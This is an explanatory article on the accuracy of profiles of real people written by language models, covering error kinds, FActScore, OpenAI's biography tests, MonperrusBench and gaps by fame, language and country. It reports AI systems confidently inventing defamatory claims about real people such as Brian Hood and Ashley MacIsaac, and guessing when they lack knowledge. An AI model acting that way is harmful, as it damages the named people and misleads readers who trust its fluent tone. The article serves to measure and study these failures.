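# How reliable are the profiles of public figures that language models write?

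## What happens when a language model is asked to introduce a real person?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies train these models on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, and offer them to the public as chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If a user types "Write a short introduction to Nicola Sturgeon", the assistant produces a profile, or short prose description of a real person, within seconds. The profile usually gives her birth date, education, career and an achievement or two, in the even tone of an encyclopedia.

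A profile consists of claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. "Sturgeon, a lawyer from Irvine, led the Scottish National Party" contains three: her profession, her home town and her party office. One measure of a profile's quality is factual precision, the share of its claims that a chosen source supports. If a biography supports 17 of 20 claims, precision is 85 percent. The figure depends on the source, because a true claim that the biography leaves out still counts as unsupported.

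### From request to sentence

The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the user's request and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the profile has reached "She first won office in". Nearly all the probability may fall on one year if she is a head of government whose career appears in thousands of training documents, but it may spread over a dozen plausible years if she is a town councillor with three newspaper mentions. The software still picks a year, and the sentence is worded the same way in both cases.

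The model does not look anything up in this procedure. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model's predictions fit the training text, and the model's stored knowledge about a person is what it can state from those weights alone. Shao's commentary *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) argues that false output persists because the program predicts a likely next word from statistical patterns, with no awareness of whether the result is accurate. Shao also suspects that fluency and an authoritative tone make readers more trusting, but calls for tests of that idea.

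Good prose is a poor guide to a profile's accuracy. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out that current models are fluent by default, so fluency cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, and that an error stated with confidence gives the reader no cue to check it. In October 2025, a user tried to correct ChatGPT after it had referred to Francis as the reigning pope. The National Catholic Register printed its reply, "Pope Leo XIV does not exist". Leo had been pope since May. A model can instead abstain by saying that it does not know.

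The pope's case depends on the training cut-off, the date after which a model's training text stops. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the data sheet for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives a cut-off of June 2026, so the model was released without stored knowledge of July and August. The sheet for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026. A model's knowledge can also thin out before its training text ends. Anthropic defines a "reliable" cut-off as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For its older Claude Haiku 4.5, that date is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training text. An appointment made between those dates may or may not be in the model's stored knowledge.

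Assistants usually get around the cut-off through retrieval: they search the web and copy passages from the results into the model's input. The model then predicts tokens as before, but with those passages included in the text it continues. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change in the information available to the model. It adds that a model can still misread a fetched page or fail to resolve a conflict between the page and its stored knowledge. The page itself may also be unsuitable. RNZ (2025) reported that when Radio France asked Google's Gemini about a gesture Elon Musk had made at Donald Trump's inauguration, the answer repeated a joke from a comedian's satirical column as fact.

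### Three faults

The best-known fault is hallucination, in which a model makes up a claim that is not supported by its training text or any source available to it. For example, one model generated a false claim that a former student had accused the American law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment, and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article dated 21 March 2018.

An outdated claim is one that used to be true. In a 2025 test of AI assistants by 22 public broadcasters, journalists at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle received answers that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Thousands of documents call Scholz the chancellor, and all of them were correct when they were written, so the claim was outdated rather than invented.

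In an identity mix-up, facts about one person are included in the description of another with the same or a similar name. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert in December 2025 after the hosts, a First Nation north of Halifax, confronted him with a Google summary that listed convictions for sexual assault and other offences. The convictions were not his, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1316* attributes the error to an apparent mistaken identity.

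### Eight kinds of personal-data error

These three faults differ in where the wrong claim came from. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, instead sort errors by which part of the description is wrong. They searched three public databases of AI incidents and the complaints filed by the privacy organisation noyb, found very few documented cases about people, and filled the gaps from research on known weaknesses of language models. Their first draft had five kinds of error, which they expanded to eight after discussions with other experts.

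| Kind | What goes wrong | Model output | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The statement about the person is an invention | Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a convicted murderer | He has no connection with any murder |
| Role | The event is real, the person's part in it is wrong | Brian Hood is a convict in a bribery scandal | He was the whistleblower |
| Relation | Two parties do have a link, of another kind | Mark Walters was treasurer of the Second Amendment Foundation | He received an award from it |
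| Identity | Details belong to a namesake | The actor Michael Jordan comes from Brooklyn | The actor's birthplace is Santa Ana; Brooklyn is the basketball player's |
| Time | A date is wrong, or the information is stale | Nicola Sturgeon, as first minister, launched a campaign in December 2024 | She resigned in February 2023 |
| Location | The place is wrong | Barack Obama's birthplace is Kenya | It is Hawaii |
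| Context | The setting or sense of a statement is lost | Bob Marley said in an interview that he shot a sheriff | The line comes from his song |
| Inference | The model adds a conclusion about the person | Alice is a woman and a mother | Alice is a woman without children |

Brian Hood's case shows how small the change can be. In the early 2000s agents of Securency, at that time a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, paid bribes abroad, and Hood alerted the authorities and journalists. He became mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, in November 2022. Members of the public then told him that ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in the scandal, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). Hood tried it for himself. The answers, he said in an interview that the Law Society Journal quotes, had him charged, convicted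 and jailed for 30 months. (He threatened to sue and later gave up the case, mainly because of the cost, as The Courier reported.)

That output was right about the scandal, the company and Hood's involvement, and wrong only about which side he was on. A search for his name with "Securency" and "bribery" brings up genuine articles containing all those terms, so a checker who matches names and topics would accept the claim. The same thing happened to Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter. In August 2024 Microsoft's Bing Copilot presented him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered for his newspaper, along with his home address and telephone number.

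An error of relation requires a real link between real parties. If the model invents the link, for example by naming an employer the person never had any dealings with, Magnussen and Böhme count it as an error of fact. Errors of identity include blended lives as well as swapped details. One of their examples is a "Senator Grundy" who served in the US Senate from 1829 to 1838 and again from 1929 to 1930, a merger of Felix Grundy and Joseph R. Grundy. Errors of time include claims that were never true as well as outdated ones. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2019" was never true, since he was at Juventus by then, whereas the claim about Sturgeon was outdated because she had been first minister.

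A single sentence can also be wrong in several ways. Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York State Assembly, had called for another politician to resign over a sexual harassment case. A model misstated his role by describing him as the accused, and it invented the claim that he had lost his committee assignments. A sentence can also mislead by leaving something out, as when "Eve killed Alice" omits that the killing happened in a video game. Some statements, such as a claim that someone is cruel, can't be confirmed or refuted from any record.

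The classification is useful as a list of things to look for, but it comes from an opinion paper that doesn't report how often each kind occurs. Several of the paper's examples (Alice, Bob, Eve) are made up, and Magnussen and Böhme expect to revise the classification as more cases come in.

The paper's table mistakenly lists the Jordan from Brooklyn as a baseball player, which he was for one season in the minor leagues. Someone who used that table as reference data (records treated as correct) could mark "basketball player" as an error.

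### Is an outdated claim a hallucination?

Magnussen and Böhme compared three influential papers on hallucination and found no agreement on which errors the word covers. Outdated claims are among the disputed cases.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens*, a test suite from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, that outdated answers should not count as hallucinations. They give the example of a model with a September 2023 cut-off that answers "Tokyo" when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is wrong after the Paris games of 2024, but because it agrees with everything in the training text, they write that it "should not be considered a hallucination". They define hallucination as a mismatch between the output and what the model had access to, in training or in the request. They use a separate term, factuality, for whether the output matches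 the world.

Others define hallucination more broadly. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, counts any answer that contradicts verified factual sources as a factual hallucination, with no exemption for answers that used to be right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites an earlier survey that lists outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination. Kim and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination if it is stated confidently, but not if it comes with an expression of doubt. They name missing knowledge from after the cut-off as one cause. They also audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error.

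Liu and colleagues offer a way to state the disagreement exactly. They argue that every verdict of "hallucination" assumes a reference for what is true, a view of that reference which the model has, and a rule for conflicts between sources. Given those, each claim counts as true, false or unknown, and a text contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. For example, "Nicola Sturgeon is first minister of Scotland" is true if the reference is training text that ends in 2022, but false if it is the world of December 2024. The claim lacks an as-of date, the date for which someone asserts it to be true.

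On this view, much of the disagreement is about which standard to use. For profiles, the narrow definition still has the stronger case because it separates faults that need different remedies. Bang and colleagues point out that abstention prevents invented content but adds no knowledge, whereas an outdated answer needs new information, for instance through retrieval. Their definition is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training text. To build their own test, they had to assume that this text included Wikipedia.

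Separating these errors also matters for checking, whether the checker is a person or a judge model, which is a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim. A checker can usually catch a hallucination by looking for a source and finding none, provided that the checker opens the cited article instead of trusting the citation. Plenty of sources support an outdated claim, so the checker has to look at their dates. With an identity mix-up, the source may be recent and accurate, and the checker has to confirm that it is about the right person by comparing birth dates, professions or places. Even that would not have caught the error about Hood, because the articles were about him. A checker would have had to read them closely enough to see who had reported the bribes and who had paid them.

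## How often are these profiles wrong?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety and testing report for its GPT-5 models, provides the most informative figures. When gpt-5-thinking wrote biographies from stored knowledge, 3.7 percent of its claims were wrong. With web browsing, the share fell to 1.0 percent. Two years earlier, human checkers had found support for only 58 percent of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. The improvement is large, but smaller than these numbers suggest, because the two tests counted different things as errors. Since a profile contains dozens of claims, even a low error rate per claim puts a mistake in many profiles.

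### The formula and its first use

Let *n* be the number of claims in a profile and *s* the number of those claims that a chosen source supports. Then

factual precision = *s* / *n*

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, applied this measure to biographies written by language models and averaged it over many people to get a score for each model. If a model writes profiles of *m* people, its FActScore is

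(*s*₁/*n*₁ + *s*₂/*n*₂ + … + *s*ₘ/*n*ₘ) / *m*

People whom the model declines to describe drop out of the average altogether.

Min and colleagues state that the formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. For public figures, equal weighting is the hardest of these assumptions to accept. In a profile of 30 claims, the false statement that Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a convicted murderer lowers the score by 3.3 points, as much as a wrong birth year does. The formula also ignores omissions, so a profile that said only "Nicola Sturgeon is a Scottish politician" would earn a perfect score.

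For the first test, Min and colleagues used Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, to choose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and a wide range of nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. They sent the prompt "Tell me a bio of [name]" to InstructGPT (an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT), ChatGPT, and Perplexity AI, which combined a language model with a search engine. Freelancers split each answer into claims, and other freelancers compared the claims with English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. When two people checked the same biography, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the claims, depending on the model.

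| Model (all figures in percent) | Supported by Wikipedia | Without support | Off the subject | No answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 58.3 |
| Perplexity AI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 71.5 |

ChatGPT's well-known score of 58 percent is the share of its claims that had support, counting only the 85.8 percent of requests that it answered (50.0 divided by 85.8). Off-topic claims lower the score even if they are true. Without them, roughly 65 percent of ChatGPT's claims and 85 percent of Perplexity's had support.

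Not every unsupported claim was false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For example, Perplexity wrote that the pitcher Eric Hacker had been a league's pitcher of the year, when he had been its pitcher of the week. In seven more, nothing on the relevant page supported the claim. But five claims were matters of opinion, one was irrelevant, one involved an inconsistency in Wikipedia, and three had been rejected by mistake. One checker had rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which appears on the newspaper's Wikipedia page instead of his own.

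Because paying people to check biographies from every new model would have been expensive, Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker and ran it on 6,500 biographies from 13 more models. The checker's scores came within 2 percent of the human ones. OpenAI reused the same biography requests in 2025.

### OpenAI's biography test of August 2025

OpenAI combined the biography requests from FActScore with two sets of machine-written questions from LongFact, which call for long answers about particular things or general concepts. It used its own o3 model to check the answers. First, o3 listed every factual claim in the answer that was relevant to the request. OpenAI then gave these claims, in batches of ten, to a fresh copy of o3 with web access, along with the request and the full answer. This copy marked each claim true, false or unsure.

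OpenAI tested seven models without browsing and reports results with browsing for five of them. The table adds the share of profiles that would contain at least one error if each had 30 claims, a calculation explained below.

| Model | Wrong claims, no browsing | Profiles with an error | Wrong claims, browsing | Profiles with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 68% | 1.0% | 26% |
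| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 68% | 1.0% | 26% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 91% | 2.1% | 47% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9% | 88% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | 82% | – | – |
| o3 | 24.2% | over 99% | 5.7% | 83% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | over 99% | 5.1% | 79% |

(The published figures are in bar charts whose legends are easy to misread. Only this order of the models fits OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three sets of questions, with and without browsing.)

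OpenAI calls these numbers hallucination rates, but the judge looked only for false claims, whatever their cause. A former office given as current, or a fact about someone else with the same name, would count as well as an invention.

The comparison with o3 makes gpt-5-thinking look like a bigger improvement than it is. GPT-4o, which was more than a year old by then, got 5.6 percent of its claims wrong. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking was about a third lower, and that of gpt-5-main, which OpenAI presents as GPT-4o's successor, was slightly higher. The table shows unusually high error rates for o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Browsing removed most of their errors.

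OpenAI found that gpt-5-main's error rate per claim was 26 percent lower than GPT-4o's on requests resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled. The model did not show the same improvement on biographies. A general claim that a new model makes fewer factual errors may therefore not hold for profiles of people.

It also seems odd that gpt-5-thinking and its "mini" version have the same error rate on biographies. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the larger model answered 55 percent correctly without the web and the smaller one only 22 percent. If the smaller model has learned so many fewer facts, it can match the larger one's error rate only by making safer claims or declining to answer more often. OpenAI reports neither the number of claims per biography nor the number of refusals, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

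### How far to trust the judge

OpenAI compared an automatic judge with people on the test of everyday conversations, but not on the biographies. Humans assessed claims the judge had extracted and agreed with its verdict on 75 percent of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the humans did.

The 75 percent agreement rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not report what share of the claims were true. If 19 claims in 20 were true, a judge that approved every claim would agree with a perfect human checker 95 percent of the time. The inspection of the disagreements is therefore the stronger evidence, but OpenAI did it itself and reports no numbers from it.

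The judge's mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a share *e* of the claims is wrong, the judge catches a share *d* of those, and it wrongly rejects a share *f* of the true ones. The measured error rate is then

*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A judge that catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 1 percent of true claims would report an error rate of 1.9 percent when the true rate is 1 percent, and 22 percent when the true rate is 24 percent. The large gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking is therefore reliable, but it is much less certain whether gpt-5-thinking's true error rate with browsing is 1.0 percent, half that, or double.

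These details also limit the comparison with 2023. Min and colleagues required support in Wikipedia, while OpenAI's judge could use the whole web and had a separate verdict for claims it could not settle. OpenAI also excluded irrelevant claims. Excluding them from the 2023 data lowers ChatGPT's unsupported share from 42 percent to about 35, and some of the remaining unsupported claims were surely true. A fall from somewhere below 35 percent to 3.7 percent is still roughly tenfold.

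### From claims to whole profiles

Someone who reads or reuses a profile usually wants to know whether the whole text is right. If each of *n* claims has the same probability *e* of being wrong, and an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The biographies in the 2023 test averaged 26 to 41 claims in 110 to 155 words, depending on the model, so 30 claims is realistic for a short profile. At gpt-5-thinking's error rate of 3.7 percent per claim, the chance of at least one error in such a profile is 1 − 0.963³⁰, or 68 percent. At the 1.0 percent rate with browsing, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 percent.

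For 95 percent of 30-claim profiles to contain no errors, only about one claim in 600 (0.17 percent) could be wrong. That is a sixth of the error rate OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking with browsing.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, university and career all wrong. A wrong starting year can lead to a wrong length of service later in the profile. Models are also far more accurate about some people than others, so errors are concentrated in the profiles of lesser-known people. For a given error rate, clustering leaves more profiles free of errors and puts more errors in the rest.

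Suppose that half the people are well known and a model gets 1 percent of its claims about them wrong, but gets 6.4 percent wrong for the other half. The average is still 3.7 percent, but the share of profiles with an error falls from 68 percent to 56 percent. In the extreme case, 3.7 percent of the profiles would be wrong in every claim and the rest would have no errors.

If 1 percent of claims are wrong, between 1 and 30 percent of 30-claim profiles contain at least one error. The estimate of 26 percent, which assumes that errors are independent, is near the top of that range, so the true figure is probably lower. The average number of errors per profile does not depend on that assumption. It is 1.1 without browsing (30 × 0.037) and 0.3 with it (30 × 0.01).

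These figures don't separate trivial errors from serious ones. OpenAI published a separate figure for major errors in everyday conversations, but not in biographies. In the everyday conversations, gpt-5-thinking's error rate per claim was 65 percent lower than o3's, and its share of answers with at least one major error was 78 percent lower.

### A researcher checks his own biography

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, checked what language models wrote about him. He therefore didn't have to rely on web pages and encyclopedias, which can be wrong or incomplete, or on a judge who might misread them. Between April 2025 and February 2026, he sent the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, and marked every false statement by hand. He used the developers' programming interfaces instead of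 the public chat websites and set the models to give their least random answer where possible.

Of the 33 runs in his results table, 13 had no false statements, including those of GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other 20 had at least one, and the median was two. The highest counts were nine for xAI's Grok 4 and ten or more for gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download.

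The errors resemble the details in an ordinary academic biography. Two models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981. Others credited him with a doctorate from Lille or Bordeaux (his is from Rennes), a postdoctoral post at McGill (he was at Darmstadt), software he did not write, and a major European research grant he never won. Several made up research groups with plausible acronyms. A stranger would have no reason to doubt any of these, and might find no page that contradicts them when checking the web.

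Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, made no errors, while Gemini 3 Pro, which Monperrus tested in preview in November 2025, made four. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made none, but GPT-5.1 made two.

These counts are too limited to rank the models, because each comes from a single profile. If a model averages one error per profile and the errors fall at random, 37 percent of its profiles will contain no errors and 26 percent will contain two or more. Chance alone could therefore easily explain why one model made no errors and another made two.

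The error counts also favour short answers. gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest answer and made the most errors, while GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest, an eighth as long, and made none. Factual precision, the share of claims that are true, can't be calculated without the number of true claims in each answer. By error count alone, a model that wrote two cautious sentences with no errors would rank above one that wrote 40 correct statements and one false one. The Chinese model Qwen3-235B wrote that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as a fair statement about his fame but calls the lack of any biography a different kind of failure.

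He is also only one person, with an uncommon name and no known namesakes, so the test was unlikely to produce an identity mix-up. He is a researcher with a public record of papers and software, so he is an imperfect stand-in for private individuals, politicians or actors. The test is good evidence of what errors look like to the one person who can recognise all of them, but much weaker evidence of how common they are.

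Monperrus then tested whether models could find the errors. He gave each biography to five judge models, along with a list of every false statement he had found across all the runs, and asked which of those statements appeared in the text. He scored the judges on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

| Judge | Flags that were right | Known errors found | F1 |
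|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 99% | 88% | 0.93 |

The judges were given the answers, which made their task much easier than checking a profile. Even so, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, missed an eighth of the known errors, and about a third of GPT-5.2's flags were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had also made four errors in its own biography of Monperrus. A model that reads carefully can match a text against a list well without knowing much about the person.

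### What a refusal does to the score

A model that doesn't know a fact about a person can guess or abstain, and published error rates differ in how they treat the two. PersonQA is a set of questions about people with publicly available answers. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported the share of these questions each model answered correctly and a "hallucination rate". Both appear to be shares of all questions, so the remainder is mainly abstentions. The table adds two models' SimpleQA results from the GPT-5 card, which are reported the same way. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures by division.

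| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, out of answers given | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |

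The newer o3 answered more questions about people correctly than o1 did, but it also gave twice as many wrong answers because it rarely declined to answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini gave about the same number of correct answers, but gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong ones because it declined to answer half the questions.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. On PersonQA, 57 percent of the answers o4-mini gave were wrong, compared with 36 percent for o3. But among the questions each model failed to answer correctly, o3 gave a wrong answer instead of declining 80 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for o4-mini. Both calculations are valid. Someone who already has an answer needs the first, since it gives the chance that the answer is wrong. The second measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

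When a model abstains in a profile, it usually does so by leaving a fact out. It can omit a councillor's birth year, for example, and no reader will notice. Factual precision rises with every doubtful claim the model omits, so developers can improve it by making profiles less detailed. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measuring missing facts to later work.

### The newest models

The most widely quoted hallucination rates of 2026 measure the habit of guessing. They come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis with difficult questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

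wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. In April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57 percent, and a hallucination rate of 86 percent. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37 of every 100 questions, which is 86 percent of the 43 it didn't answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate was 36 percent.

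A low rate can be just as misleading. Before the test's October 2026 revision, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. The rate was probably that low because the model rarely attempted an answer.

For this reason Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than wrong. Shortly before the October revision, the best score was 44. Artificial Analysis (2026) then removed questions that had become too easy and those it had made public, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the revised version, so older and newer results are not directly comparable.

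On the revised test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and about 5 percent wrongly, and gave partial answers or none to the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, 68 percent, but its net score of 46 implies that it also answered about 22 percent wrongly. It tended to guess on questions that Carbon would leave unanswered.

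Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came later. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) that only Fable 5.2 beats Astra on accuracy. It puts the hallucination rate at 59 percent for Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, but gives no rate for Fable 5.2. If Astra answers about two thirds of the questions correctly, a rate of 59 percent would mean that it answers about a fifth of all questions wrongly.

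These rates don't measure the share of false claims in a profile, because the questions are hard by design and the model can't choose their subjects. In a profile the model picks its own claims, and most are easy ones, such as a profession or a nationality. GPT-4o answered 52 percent of the SimpleQA questions wrongly but got only 5.6 percent of its claims in biographies wrong. AA-Omniscience does indicate how a model is likely to behave when it doesn't know the facts it needs, for instance when a user insists on a birth date or a list of awards.

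OpenAI's recent reports don't provide the missing evidence, because the company has changed what it tests. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on the models behind ChatGPT, uses three sets of requests: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model with web access looks for errors, and OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses only conversations in which users had flagged an error. It reports that Astra does substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at avoiding errors altogether and at not repeating the one the user flagged.

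Neither hallucination test uses the 2025 biographies, so no later figures are directly comparable to those for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also warns in both reports that it chose these requests for their difficulty and that error rates will be much higher than in ordinary use. The selection may also exaggerate new models' improvement over older ones, because conversations enter the flagged set when an older model fails on them, and some of those failures were chance errors that the older model would not repeat if it tried again.

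Two outside researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, objected that the September test is too poorly described to interpret. They told Fortune that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). On launch day, OpenAI's announcement first listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent and later as 2 percent. By the following evening, it listed 4.2 percent again. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as large as the rate itself.

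## Which people, and which kinds of profile, come out worst?

Models make the most mistakes about people whom few documents mention. For the 2023 biography test, Min and colleagues grouped people by how often they appeared in large collections of training text. ChatGPT's factual precision was about 80 percent for the people mentioned most often and 16 percent for those mentioned least. Perplexity AI's precision also fell, by half, even though it could search the web.

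Newer models score higher overall but still do worse on less-known people. *ADAM* (Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions about some 1,650 people from all over the world, grouped by views of their English Wikipedia pages. On plain recall questions, asked in English and without retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73 percent correctly for the least-viewed people and 90 percent for the most-viewed. The real gap is probably wider, because everyone in the test has a Wikipedia page and the study used the most-viewed members of the bottom group to represent it. A model that knows nothing also has a fair chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer correctly.

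The largest recent study tests the more basic question of whether a model recognises a person at all. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, products and other named things. They gave each name with a role, an employer or a field, and invited the model to answer "unknown". A judge model counted the subject as recognised if the answer contained at least one correct, specific fact that was neither in the question nor easy to guess.

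| Group | Average share of models that recognised a member |
|---|---|
| Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates | over 95% |
| Computer science professors | 55% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| People listed as authors of the GPT-5 system card | 9% |

A model can recognize a person and still get most of the facts in their profile wrong. But a model that can't produce a single correct, specific fact about someone has no basis for a profile, and many models write one anyway. About a third of the roughly 128,000 answers that weren't refusals contained no fact that earned credit. Some of these answers were just vague, while others were confident biographies that were entirely invented. The most extreme inventions were about little-known researchers with common names.

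Professional distinction is a poor predictor of whether models recognise someone. The usual measures of a researcher's output and citations explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition. Models were more likely to recognise people whose names were attached to a product or method that people write about. Johnny Ho won three gold medals at the informatics olympiad and co-founded Perplexity, but only 28 percent of the models recognised him, while 75 percent recognised his co-founder Aravind Srinivas and 89 percent recognised the company.

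Newer models recognise more people, but the gains are mainly among those in the middle. With each year's advance in a model's training cut-off, recognition of computer science professors rose by about 30 percentage points, compared with 7 for the olympiad medallists and 2 for the system card's authors. Li and Shi attribute the general rise to models becoming more capable and more likely to commit to an answer.

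### Language, country and gender

Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested in *Multi-FAct* whether the language of the request affects factual precision. They asked models in nine languages for biographies of the people who led each country in 2015. GPT-3.5 translated the answers into English, and an automatic version of FActScore checked the claims against English Wikipedia. The table gives factual precision for seven of the languages and three models of that period.

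| Language | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Spanish | 63% | 59% | 70% |
| Swahili | 62% | 65% | 62% |
| Bengali | 58% | 58% | 36% |
| Arabic | 53% | 51% | 45% |
| Chinese | 49% | 53% | 43% |
| Korean | 48% | 52% | 45% |

Shafayat and colleagues conclude that English has a consistent advantage and that the models favour North America and Europe, but their figures support only weaker claims. English answers did contain the most correct facts, largely because they were longer, but GPT-4 Turbo's precision was at least as good in Spanish, German and Swahili. Leaders from the Americas and Europe dominated the 20 most accurate biographies in most languages. However, the gap between the best and worst continents' averages was at most about 7 points in any language, and under 3 in English, while the gap between languages reached 15 points.

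Part of the language gap may arise because the test uses English Wikipedia as its reference, which can lack true details that only Chinese-language sources record. The test also covers only national leaders, who are among the best-documented people in any country, so it can't show whether a profile of a provincial governor in Kenya would be as reliable as one of a governor in Canada.

A broader study suggests that models don't consistently do worse in smaller languages. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) estimated how often six families of open models hallucinate in long answers to knowledge questions in 30 languages. After adjusting for answer length, it found no apparent link between the hallucination rate and how much of the web is in each language. In the biographical quiz by Cekinmez and colleagues, models without retrieval did slightly better in the language of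 the person's birthplace than in English.

On average, 64 percent of models recognised a computer science professor working in the United States, compared with 33 percent for China and 26 percent for India. Li and Shi attribute this to the amount of English text about a researcher outside their papers, such as newsletters, podcasts and tutorials. Within the United States, the models recognised professors at MIT and Berkeley more often than professors at San Diego and Irvine with similar citation counts, which fits that explanation.

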